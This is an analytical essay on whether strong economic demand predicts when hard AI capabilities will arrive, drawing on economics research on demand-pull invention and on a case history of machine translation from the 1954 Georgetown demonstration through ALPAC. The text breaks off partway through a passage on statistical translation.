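# Does strong economic demand predict that a hard AI capability will arrive?

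## The argument from demand and how to test it

Economic demand for a capability is what buyers, investors or governments would pay for it if it existed. Technology forecasters often argue that somebody will build a capability because it would be worth a fortune. This argument is the inference from demand, whether or not it includes a date. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, rely heavily on it, since such AI would be worth more than almost any product in history. When doubters point to something current systems cannot do, others often reply that the gap is bound to close because so much money is at stake.

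Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, that agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created because they will provide immense utility". They give the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps, but a person still has to push it, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same is true of nearly every job, so they expect nearly every job to be fully automated.

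The essay's argument rests on demand and on two claims about feasibility: that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, and that a machine could in principle do any task. These claims do not establish when a capability will arrive. A task that a machine could do in principle might be automated in five years or in two hundred, and "soon after it becomes possible" gives no date unless we know when it will become possible.

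### Three claims of different strength

People who argue from demand may be making any of three claims:

1. Demand brings more effort.
2. Demand brings eventual arrival.
3. Demand brings arrival by a given date.

Counting money and people is enough to support the claim about effort. AI easily meets this standard, since global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

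Demand alone doesn't show that a capability will eventually arrive. If a technical barrier (a gap in knowledge or engineering, rather than a law or a lack of interest) blocks it now, we also need a reason to think that effort will remove the barrier. Past cases can provide that reason if they include the ones where effort failed. The claim that a capability will eventually arrive is also hard to test because it has no deadline. A capability that people have wanted for sixty years without getting it might still arrive. Barnett and his co-authors make this kind of claim about full automation, since they give no year for it.

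Predicting a date also requires some idea of how much work the barrier will take, how fast that work is going, and how long it takes to turn a result into a product. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, comes close to providing this. Alexander is answering people who say that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never reach general human ability without a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has already lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting *t* more. In its usual form, the rule puts the chance that the wait ends within the next *s* years at *s*/(*t* + *s*), which reaches 25 percent when *s* is a third of *t*. Nine years have passed since the transformer, the design that language models use, so by this rule an advance of that size has a 25 percent chance of coming within three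 years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old by his count, so an advance that big has the same chance of coming within about five years.

Demand enters the argument only after that arithmetic, in the claim that well-funded laboratories can immediately put large amounts of computing power into any new paradigm. On this view, a stall in the current paradigm would mean only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried proposals they already had. The estimate of a few months is the weak part, because it assumes that one of those proposals works, which a laboratory's budget cannot guarantee.

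People can easily confuse the three claims and draw a conclusion about dates from evidence about effort. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that theories of what drives AI progress are seldom detailed enough to check, and the inference from demand is an example.

### From value to an affordable product

Demand for a capability leads to its arrival only if four steps succeed, and any of them can fail. First, someone has to commit money because the capability would be valuable, which means spending the money or promising it by contract. The money then has to fund research on the missing piece, the research has to succeed technically, and the result has to become a product that buyers can afford.

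A valuable capability may not attract investment if the people who would benefit cannot pay for it, or if the inventor expects to keep little of the benefit. Even when a product succeeds, some of the benefit goes to users instead of the developer. Stanford HAI estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI (what users would have paid, minus what they did pay) was $172 billion a year by early 2026, and developers receive none of this as revenue. AI is still well funded. Milmo (2026), in *‘We could hit a wall’*, reports an estimated $2.9 trillion going into data centres.

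It is less clear whether that money will help find the missing piece. Spending on data centres scales up a known method. If overcoming the barrier takes a new idea, data centres help only indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes prominent researchers who think the field is in this position. Yann LeCun, who has since left Meta, said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the field was back in an "age of research", only with bigger computers. Billions of dollars now back the alternatives. So demand has widened the search, as the claim about effort predicts, but the search may not find anything.

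Then the effort has to work. Most of the dispute is about this step, and evidence about spending does not settle it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned in Milmo's article that progress towards general AI could stall and that a financial crash might follow. Brundage notes that people who model progress in clean energy have used funding as a stand-in for effort. This is convenient, but it prevents them from seeing when funding does not lead to effort.

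Finally, a thing can work and still cost too much, or fail too often, for anyone to want it at the price.

Demand affects some steps in the chain more than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose a capability is clearly valuable, and a forecaster estimates the probability of each later step, assuming the earlier ones succeed: 95 percent for funding, 95 percent for effort on the right problem, 40 percent for technical success and 80 percent for an affordable product.

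0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.29

If demand grew without limit, so that money and effort became certain, the answer would rise to 0.32. To get much further, the extra effort would have to raise the 40 percent itself, and it may well do so. Economists have tried to measure how strongly invention responds to demand as an elasticity, the percentage change in inventions that goes with a one percent change in the size of the market. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs, including funding and researcher effort (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents thought that all five had contributed substantially. But they were judging a decade in which the work had paid off, and so many of them answered exactly 0 or 100 percent that the surveyors suspected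 some had misread the question.

When firms make little use of an AI system, the system may be unable to do the job or the firms may be slow to change, and it can be hard to tell which step has failed. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats capability and diffusion as separate sources of disagreement among experts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities. He argues that companies hire people all the time and that an AI that really matched a knowledge worker would be easier to take on than a person, so buyers would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. If he is right, there was enough demand and money, and the failure was technical. His argument works best for a complete substitute for a worker. If a system does only half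 of a job, the firm has to reorganise the other half, which takes time.

### When has a capability arrived?

Arguments about whether a capability has "arrived" are often about what the word means. It can refer to three levels. A capability has been demonstrated when it has worked at least once, under conditions its makers chose. It is a working product when customers can buy it and rely on it for the job. It is in wide use at an acceptable cost when a large share of the people who wanted it have it, at a price they will pay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan draws similar distinctions for AI: the language model is the method, the AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps with it are the early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products.

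Suppose growers would pay a billion dollars a year for a machine that picks strawberries, so an analyst predicts that one will arrive within ten years. In year seven, a university robot clears a greenhouse row while its designers stand by. In year fourteen, a company starts selling a picker that can handle only flat fields and one variety of berry, at twice the cost of a human crew. In year thirty, machines pick most of the crop for less than people would. The analyst was right with three years to spare if a demonstration counts as arrival, four years late if a product does, and twenty years late if wide use does. Anyone who chooses the level after the event can therefore choose the verdict. If the price had never come down, the first two verdicts would be the same, but wide use would never have come.

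The way a question is asked can shift expert forecasts by decades. Grace and her colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year, whether or not it would choose to, so their definition excludes demand. They then asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The surveyors do not know why the dates differ so much. One possible explanation they give is that respondents may have considered adoption when answering about occupations, despite the instruction. The lead-up to the two questions also differed, so the 69-year gap is not simply the experts'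 estimate of how long adoption takes.

### Arguments that take feasibility for granted

Some of the most careful writing on incentives to build AI can't show whether demand predicts arrival, because it assumes that arrival is possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. Its section on incentives explicitly assumes that such systems have become possible and financially feasible, then asks whether anyone would have strong reasons to build them.

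Carlsmith gives a 65 percent probability that the systems will be feasible by 2070, and an 80 percent probability that there will be strong incentives to build them if they are feasible. The 65 percent is based on forecasts of AI progress, not on incentives. Most of the remaining 20 percent reflects doubt about the systems' usefulness, since collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic understanding. Because the 80 percent assumes feasibility, it is not evidence that the technology will arrive.

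Value is poor evidence of feasibility for a more general reason. Evidence favours a hypothesis when it is more likely to appear if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. People would pay enormous sums for a perpetual motion machine whether or not physics allowed one. The same holds for anything whose value someone estimates by asking what it would be worth if it existed.

Investment is better evidence than demand alone, since investors usually ask whether something can work before they fund it. But this evidence is weaker when the potential payoff is larger, because investors can then justify the same spending at lower odds of success. An investor who expects a trillion dollars from success can rationally spend up to $20 billion on a 2 percent chance. The potential payoff from transformative AI is extremely large, so even enormous spending on it is consistent with investors believing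 it has only a modest chance of success.

### Which cases make a fair test

Barnett and colleagues support their view with historical examples. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. These are good examples of invention following quickly once the pieces were in place, but they include only inventions that exist and leave out any that people wanted but never got.

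This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Suppose that people badly want a hundred capabilities and thirty arrive. A historian of invention who studies only those thirty will find strong demand behind every one, and may conclude that demand reliably produces inventions, even though only 30 percent of the wanted capabilities arrived. The historian has measured how often successful inventions had demand behind them, but a forecaster needs to know how often demand was followed by success. The other seventy are easy to overlook because they left no patent disputes to write about. Someone who studies only famous failures will make the opposite error and underestimate how often wanted capabilities arrive.

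The remedy is to choose cases where people could see large demand, substantial investment and a technical barrier before the outcome was known. Seven capabilities that meet these conditions are machine translation, driverless cars, robots that handle laundry and clothing, drugs for Alzheimer's disease, fuel from wood and straw, language models that state facts reliably and learn on the job, and AI that writes software and proves mathematics. Their outcomes differ widely, and some are still undecided, so a capability's absence so far does not show that it will never arrive.

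The conditions require committed money, so they exclude capabilities that people wanted but no investor would fund. This probably makes the inference from demand look slightly more reliable than it is. The seven cases are also well known, so no one could choose them without knowing how they turned out. Cases like these can show where the chain breaks and why. Estimating a base rate, meaning how often something happened across a set of comparable past cases, requires large collections of old forecasts that someone has since scored.

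AI Impacts, a research organisation, has studied a separate group of technologies, those that law or public opposition held back. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the research. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and attributes the lack of progress to scientists and environmental groups who opposed the necessary experiments. It estimates that the world lost a similar sum and at least a hundred thousand lives by doing without challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose. It also lists nuclear power, and Carlsmith adds that people avoided human cloning mainly on ethical grounds.

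These cases count against any claim that incentives always win, and Barnett and his co-authors spend much of their essay answering them. They argue that nuclear power had substitutes that cost about as much, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But that dispute is about whether people can refuse a technology they are able to build. A reactor that voters shut down had already worked, so its closure is no evidence on whether money can overcome a technical barrier. Counting it as a failure would mix the risk that a technology can't be built with the risk that people reject it. Leaving such cases out does make the record look better than someone forecasting wide use should expect, because a capability that works can still be banned.

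## What economists have measured about demand and invention

Economists have argued since the 1960s about how strongly invention responds to demand. Some hold the demand-pull view, that inventors work on whatever buyers will pay for and so invent more where there is more money to be made. Others hold the technology-push view, that invention follows advances in what is technically possible and markets form around the results. The size of the demand effect matters most for forecasting, because if it is small, even an enormous market does little to bring a missing capability closer.

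### Patents and investment

Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He assumed that many people can invent and can apply their skill to whatever pays. He also assumed that a larger market attracts more inventive work, partly because a successful invention earns more there and partly because a busy industry gives capable people more chances to run into its problems.

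To test this, he counted US patents on machinery and other capital goods and matched them to the industries that would use them. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that across as many as 23 industries, including railways, sugar, glass and paper, an industry's investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in the number of patents meant for it. The elasticity was close to 1, so an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many such patents.

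Schmookler thought that knowledge mattered too. When he counted patents by the industry that produced them, that industry's sales explained only about 43 percent of the variation. He attributed the difference to the richer science behind industries such as chemicals and electronics. He thought those industries could apply their knowledge to almost any customer's problem, so science largely determined which industries did the inventing, while demand decided which problems they worked on.

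Schmookler's sample was small and weighted towards old industries, so Scherer repeated the test on 443 large US corporations. Four technically trained students read 15,112 patents from 1976 and 1977 to work out which of 245 manufacturing industries would use each invention. Patents still rose with demand, but the relationship was weaker. Investment explained 54 percent of the variation in capital goods patents, and purchases of materials explained only 15 percent of the variation in patents on new materials. The elasticities were between 0.44 and 0.69, which means doubling the market went with 36 to 61 percent more patents.

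Before running any analysis, Scherer also sorted the industries that produced the inventions into seven groups by how rich their scientific base seemed. Sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in how much these industries patented, and adding the seven groups raised that to 81 percent. An extra million dollars of sales was associated with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in the mechanical industries.

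Some of Scherer's other results fit demand pull badly. Car and steel makers invested huge sums but drew far fewer inventions than their spending predicted, although he notes that car makers may rely on general-purpose machine tools, which his count left out. He also found no sign that fast-rising wages stimulated invention, even though they ought to make labour-saving machines more valuable.

Neither set of patent counts can show whether demand leads to invention or the reverse. A good new machine gives an industry a reason to invest, so investment and patents would rise together even if demand had no effect on inventors.

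### The 1979 critique

By the late 1970s, many researchers had gone further than Schmookler. They studied innovation firm by firm and concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on it, "calling forth" new products. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed these studies and rejected that conclusion.

One of their main objections was that the studies defined demand too broadly. Economists define demand as the relation between a price and the quantity people would buy at that price. A "need" is much looser. People needed a cure for every serious disease as badly in 1850 as they do now, so the need cannot explain why one cure came in the 1940s and another has never come. Any product that sells must also have met some need, so a researcher who looks for a need behind a successful product will always find one, and no result could count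 against the theory.

They also objected that researchers had picked their cases from innovations that had already succeeded commercially. Lists of famous inventions have the same survivorship bias, and governments were using this research to set policy.

Mowery and Rosenberg also complained that the studies left out basic research, whose results may take decades to reach a product. They added that several studies dealt with the spread of existing inventions and contained little about where inventions come from, and that some reported results that did not support their conclusions. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient. They worried that a government which believed demand was sufficient would stop funding basic research and wait for the market to supply the results.

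Schmookler's own work partly avoids this problem because he measured demand in dollars of investment, a definite quantity that could have turned out to be unrelated to patents. But patents record only the inventions people managed to make. If an industry spent twenty years failing to solve a problem, it would appear in his data as having few patents, and nothing would show how badly people had wanted a solution.

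### Two estimates from medicines

To separate the effect of demand on invention from the effect of invention on demand, economists need a change in the market that inventors did not cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the baby boom generation as such a change. As that generation moved from youth into middle age, the American market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take.

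In "Market Size in Innovation" (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to find how much people of each age spent on each category. They held that age pattern fixed and calculated how each market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if only the number and incomes of people of each age had changed. They compared this "potential market" with the number of drugs that US regulators approved in each five-year period.

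When a drug category's potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4 percent. For drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. Companies also seemed to look ahead, since the number of these drugs responded most strongly to the market's size five years later. The results held up under most of Acemoglu and Linn's checks, but when they excluded antibiotics, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 1.7 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

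Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, got a much smaller number. They used sales figures for 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate what each new drug would earn over about twenty years. Because a good drug itself increases sales, they relied on the part of revenue that they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. They counted only new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient.

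They estimated an average elasticity of 0.23, meaning that a market 10 percent larger brought about 2.3 percent more new drugs. At that rate, one more drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue. They thought this plausible because developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion at the time, and making and selling it used up around half of the revenue. The estimate depends on the method, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 when they assumed that every type of drug responded equally.

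### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the elasticities of 4 and 0.23 comes from how each team defined the market. Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, which changes only with population and income. Using records of what doctors prescribed between 1980 and 2000, they found that actual use grew by about 4 percent when the potential market grew by 1 percent, so their elasticity measured against the actual market is about 1. Even that may overstate the effect of demand, since they point out that new drugs may have caused some of the growth in use.

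That still leaves a fourfold difference, which nobody has fully explained. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons why the response should be less than proportional. Each new drug competes with the others and pushes prices down, companies duplicate each other's research, and the easy discoveries run out. In their simple model, the number of drugs grows with the square root of the number of potential customers, so twice as many drugs require four times as many customers. They also argue that an elasticity of 4 would mean that each further drug gets cheaper to invent, which seems unlikely in the pharmaceutical industry. American data may also give higher figures, because profit margins are higher in the United States.

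The measured response to demand also depends on what researchers count. Blume-Kohout and Sood estimated that after Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began to subsidise prescription drugs, a 1 percent larger market led to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. Dubois and colleagues, who report this result, suggest that trials may respond strongly to demand while the proportion that end in an effective drug falls. If so, the number of effective drugs would grow less than the number of trials.

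Both teams also removed whatever changed for all types of drug at once, so they measured how research moves between types rather than how much total research grows. When Acemoglu and Linn skipped this step, their estimate for non-generic drugs fell from about 4 to 0.22. They warn that other changes over the period affect the lower figure, but it fits the idea that companies can redirect research more easily than they can produce more discoveries overall. They cite a similar shift among air conditioner makers. From 1960 to 1980, the typical model sold at Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, its efficiency improved while its price hardly fell. Engineers already knew how to make either improvement, and prices influenced which one they worked on.

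### What the elasticities imply

If the elasticity stays constant at ε as the market grows, multiplying the size of the market by k multiplies the rate of invention by k^ε. The last column of the table gives the resulting date, assuming that an invention has the same chance of arriving each year, that the average wait would be 50 years without market growth, and that the chance rises in proportion to the rate of invention.

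| Elasticity | Rate of invention if the market doubles | Rate if the market grows tenfold | A 50-year average wait after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.17 times | 1.7 times | 29 years |
| 0.69 | 1.6 times | 4.9 times | 10 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 5 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 2 days |

At an elasticity of 0.23, doubling the market raises the rate of invention by about 17 percent, and a market ten times as large raises it by about 70 percent. That tenfold growth raises the chance that the invention arrives within ten years from 18 percent to 29 percent. At an elasticity of 1, it would raise the chance to 86 percent. The unexplained difference between the two teams' estimates is therefore large enough to change whether a forecaster should expect the invention within ten years.

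The bottom row is absurd because it stretches Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity too far. They estimated it from gradual changes in the age of the population. It may describe a market that grows by a few percent, but it cannot hold for one that grows tenfold. The lower elasticities come from ordinary variation between existing markets. None of these economists observed a market whose value suddenly became a hundred times larger, which is closer to what people imagine when they say a capability would be worth trillions.

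### One hard target

Even an accurate elasticity for medicines in general would provide little information about a particular drug that nobody yet knows how to make. Suppose a category covers ten diseases, nine of which get new drugs regularly and one of which has never had any. The tenth adds nothing to the count of new drugs, whatever the size of its potential market, so the estimated response comes almost entirely from the other nine.

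Dubois and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They measured a market by what its new drugs earned, so they had no market figure for a class in any period when it had no new drugs. They corrected for this by assuming that new drugs arrive at random around some average rate. This correction can account for a few unlucky years in a class where drugs do arrive, but it cannot identify a disease for which every attempt to develop a drug fails.

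Their results differ widely between classes of drug, which the average hides. For drugs that act on the blood, the elasticity was 0.07, and one more drug required $15.6 billion of extra revenue. For drugs that act on the nervous system, the elasticity was 0.40, and one more drug required less than $400 million. By these figures, the nervous system class is among the most responsive to revenue, even though it combines painkillers and antidepressants with treatments for Alzheimer's disease, many of which have failed in trials.

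The theory behind Acemoglu and Linn's study makes the role of difficulty explicit. Let δ be the average number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces in some category, π the yearly profit from owning the best drug there, and *r* the interest rate. If any company is free to join the race, new drugs arrive each year at the rate

n = δπ − r

as long as this is above zero. If it is not, nobody does the research.

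Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average new drug takes $2 billion of research, the best drug earns $1 billion a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Then δ is 0.5 per billion dollars, and new drugs arrive at a rate of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 a year, or roughly one every two years. If the problem were a thousand times harder, no company would work on it unless the best drug would earn more than $100 billion a year. If no amount of research would work, δ is zero, and no company would do the research however much the drug would earn.

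A forecaster who wants to predict one missing capability therefore most needs to know δ, but Acemoglu and Linn's statistical method removes it by design. They compared each category with itself at different times, which cancels any lasting difference in how hard the categories are. That was the right choice for their question because it isolates the effect of the market.

### Whether markets help to predict advances

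Drugs are unusual products, with long trials and strong patents. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) covers 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, linked by what they bought from each other and by which industries' patents cited which. If demand pull were strong, an industry should patent more after its own market grows, and growth among its customers should lead it to grow too.

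Hötte found consistent support for technology push as a driver of growth and innovation, but none for demand pull. Industries patented more, and their sales grew faster, when the industries whose inventions they built on had been patenting more. This pattern was strongest after 2000. The results count against a simple demand-pull explanation, but sales are a crude measure of what buyers would pay for something that does not exist yet, since an industry can double its sales by making more of the same product. Hötte also cautions that patent data show little about how a technology spreads, and that the forces behind innovation differ between industries and over time.

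A 1995 study by Geroski and Walters, which Hötte describes, found the reverse. Manufacturing output influenced innovation over the business cycle, with no sign that innovation influenced output. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, reviewed the older literature and concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences in research questions, definitions and models. Walsh's history of the chemical industry, which Hötte also cites, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Scientific breakthroughs opened new markets, and demand in those markets then led to many smaller improvements. If that sequence is common, demand has most of its effect after somebody has overcome the main technical barrier.

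All of this research explains past invention. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) came closer to forecasting by trying to predict advances before they happened. They used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two large distributors' catalogues to follow 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they tracked the level that only the top 1 percent of products reached, and counted an advance when that level improved by more than about 26 percent.

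They then built two forecasting models. One used only the capability's own history: how fast the best products had been improving, how long ago the last advance came, and how good the best products already were. The other added twenty indicators of the product market, including the number of products on offer, how much their specifications varied, and the competition between manufacturers. For every year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models to data from earlier years and used them to predict that year's advances.

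Adding the market indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where an advance came than to a case where none did. Random guessing would score 0.5. The indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it put the chance of an advance between 30 and 40 percent, advances followed only 10 percent of the time.

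These indicators measure demand only indirectly, because the catalogues show what manufacturers offered for sale and the data contain no prices, sales or orders. M'Hamdi and Jeong therefore could not test whether knowing what buyers would pay improves a forecast. The model may also have had too little data to learn from. The test years contained only 262 advances in total, and the earliest versions of the model had as few as 55 past cases from which to judge 24 indicators. The result still counts against forecasters' common habit of treating a crowded, competitive market as a sign that a breakthrough is close.

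In the 29 capabilities examined more closely, progress came mostly in jumps, which makes dates hard to predict even for ordinary components. Of 63 episodes of substantial progress, 49 lasted a single year. On average, 79 percent of the improvement over the three years that began with an advance came in the first year. Between jumps, the best available product often did not improve for years. M'Hamdi and Jeong want to add dated evidence on prices, orders and the cost of redesigning equipment around a new part, but they have not yet shown that this evidence would make the jumps easier to predict.

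## Machine translation

During the Cold War, the US government wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing, but most American scientists could not read Russian. For about a decade from the mid-1950s, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to make computers translate Russian. General-purpose machine translation came into wide use about half a century later than its promoters forecast, and much of what made it possible came from people working on other problems.

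Some researchers doubted the demand even then. Oettinger (1963) traced it to a belief that nations could not keep up with the growing volume of foreign technical writing, and thought the "wishful thinking of potential users" had helped spread the idea of fully automatic translation.

### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. It translated about sixty sentences, many on organic chemistry. An operator who knew no Russian entered the sentences, and the machine printed results such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

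The rules used code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "angle" or "coal", depending on the ending (*ugla* is "angle" and *uglya* is "coal"). The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", so the program checked the code on a nearby word, and after *nauka* ("science") it printed "of". These methods work when a word's form or neighbours determine its meaning, and the team had chosen the sentences itself.

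Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages, and he guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Plumb (1954) wrote in the *New York Times*, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

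### Why "pen" was hard to translate

The vocabulary could grow, but storing more words did not help the computer choose between their meanings. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had hired in 1951 to survey the field's prospects, explained the problem with a short story in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the computer has to work out whether "pen" means a playpen or a writing pen.

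Someone translating into French has to decide whether this pen is a *stylo*, for writing, or a *parc*, a playpen. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested choosing the sense by looking at enough of the surrounding words. But "the pen was in the inkstand" and "the inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, and only the second is about a playpen. A reader understands both by knowing roughly how big pens, playpens, boxes and inkstands are.

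Bar-Hillel (1960) pointed out in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that no dictionary or program of the time contained this knowledge. When colleagues suggested adding it, he replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can work out new ones when they need them. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer draw such conclusions when a person would.

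Bar-Hillel also explained why early progress was misleading. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 translations remain. The job looks almost finished, but the remaining four words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times as much effort as the first sixteen.

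Bar-Hillel did not know how often such words came up. IBM researchers later counted the corrections that editors made to four machine-translated articles, and their figures imply that about one word in twelve had the wrong meaning or an unresolved choice of meanings. Better dictionaries could have fixed some of these errors. By 1962 Bar-Hillel belonged to a small minority who thought the field had reached an impasse, and he doubted that it would get out "without a radical change in the whole approach" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

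### What ALPAC found

The three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *Language and Machines*, ALPAC's 1966 report, put government spending on machine translation research at about $20 million over ten years. All translation in the United States, public and private, cost about $22 million a year.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, took sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that the reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test, people who read physics papers in uncorrected machine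 translation scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people who read human translations.

The systems therefore needed human editors, who used up most of the savings. The committee estimated what it would cost to translate 11 million Russian words, roughly a year's supply for a large agency:

| Method | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
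| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that hired specialists to translate part-time at home. Uncorrected machine output cost $13.97 less than its work per thousand Russian words. But people took twice as long to read the machine output, which cost about 80 cents of each reader's time per thousand words. With N readers, the saving per thousand words was

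13.97 − 0.80 × N dollars

which falls below zero at eighteen readers. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations. If each copy had one reader, uncorrected machine output would have lost it about $126 per thousand words.

ALPAC also found no shortage of people to translate into English. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service's Washington office, which had no requests for full-time translators. When the committee asked government information offices whether a lack of translators had limited their work, nine clearly said yes, but seven of those said they lacked authorised posts, not qualified people. Intelligence agencies were not asking for more money for human translation, and ALPAC heard that they had too few analysts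 to read more translations. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend so much to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

The ALPAC report concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect, and recommended supporting both the scientific study of language and practical aids for human translators. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects.

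### A failure of technology or of demand?

Both causes contributed, but the technical failure mattered more. After a decade of government-backed research, ALPAC observed that the sentences from 1954 were easier to read than the output of four systems from 1964 and later, which had to translate an ordinary scientific article. One of those systems turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody had, and how soon anyone would find it was "anybody's guess". More money would have paid for more attempts, but neither Yngve nor Bar-Hillel knew of a method that only needed funding.

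Weak demand helps explain why the government stopped trying. The committee said it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need. The agencies could already buy all the translation they were willing to pay for, but they had assumed that the large number of Russian papers meant a large unmet demand.

ALPAC's measure of demand was also flawed, because it counted what people bought at 1960s prices. One government programme provided free translations to agencies, which requested five times as much as it could supply. The committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. This was a fair point about translators' jobs, but machine translation eventually became free to most of its users, who now use it for web pages, menus and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate. A forecaster who relied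 on existing spending would have badly underestimated this market, but even knowing its eventual size would not have helped them predict when machine translation would arrive.

### Where the solution came from

Hand-written rules did succeed on predictable text with a small vocabulary. From 1977, a system built at the University of Montreal translated Canada's public weather forecasts from English into French with little human correction. The Canadian government needed the forecasts in both languages and paid for the system, so demand was met in this case, but only for a narrow kind of text.

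The first general advance came in the late 1980s from a group at IBM whose members had worked on speech recognition. They stopped writing rules and had a computer estimate probabilities from text that people had already translated. For a source sentence *s*, their system looked for the translation *t* with the highest value of

P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*)

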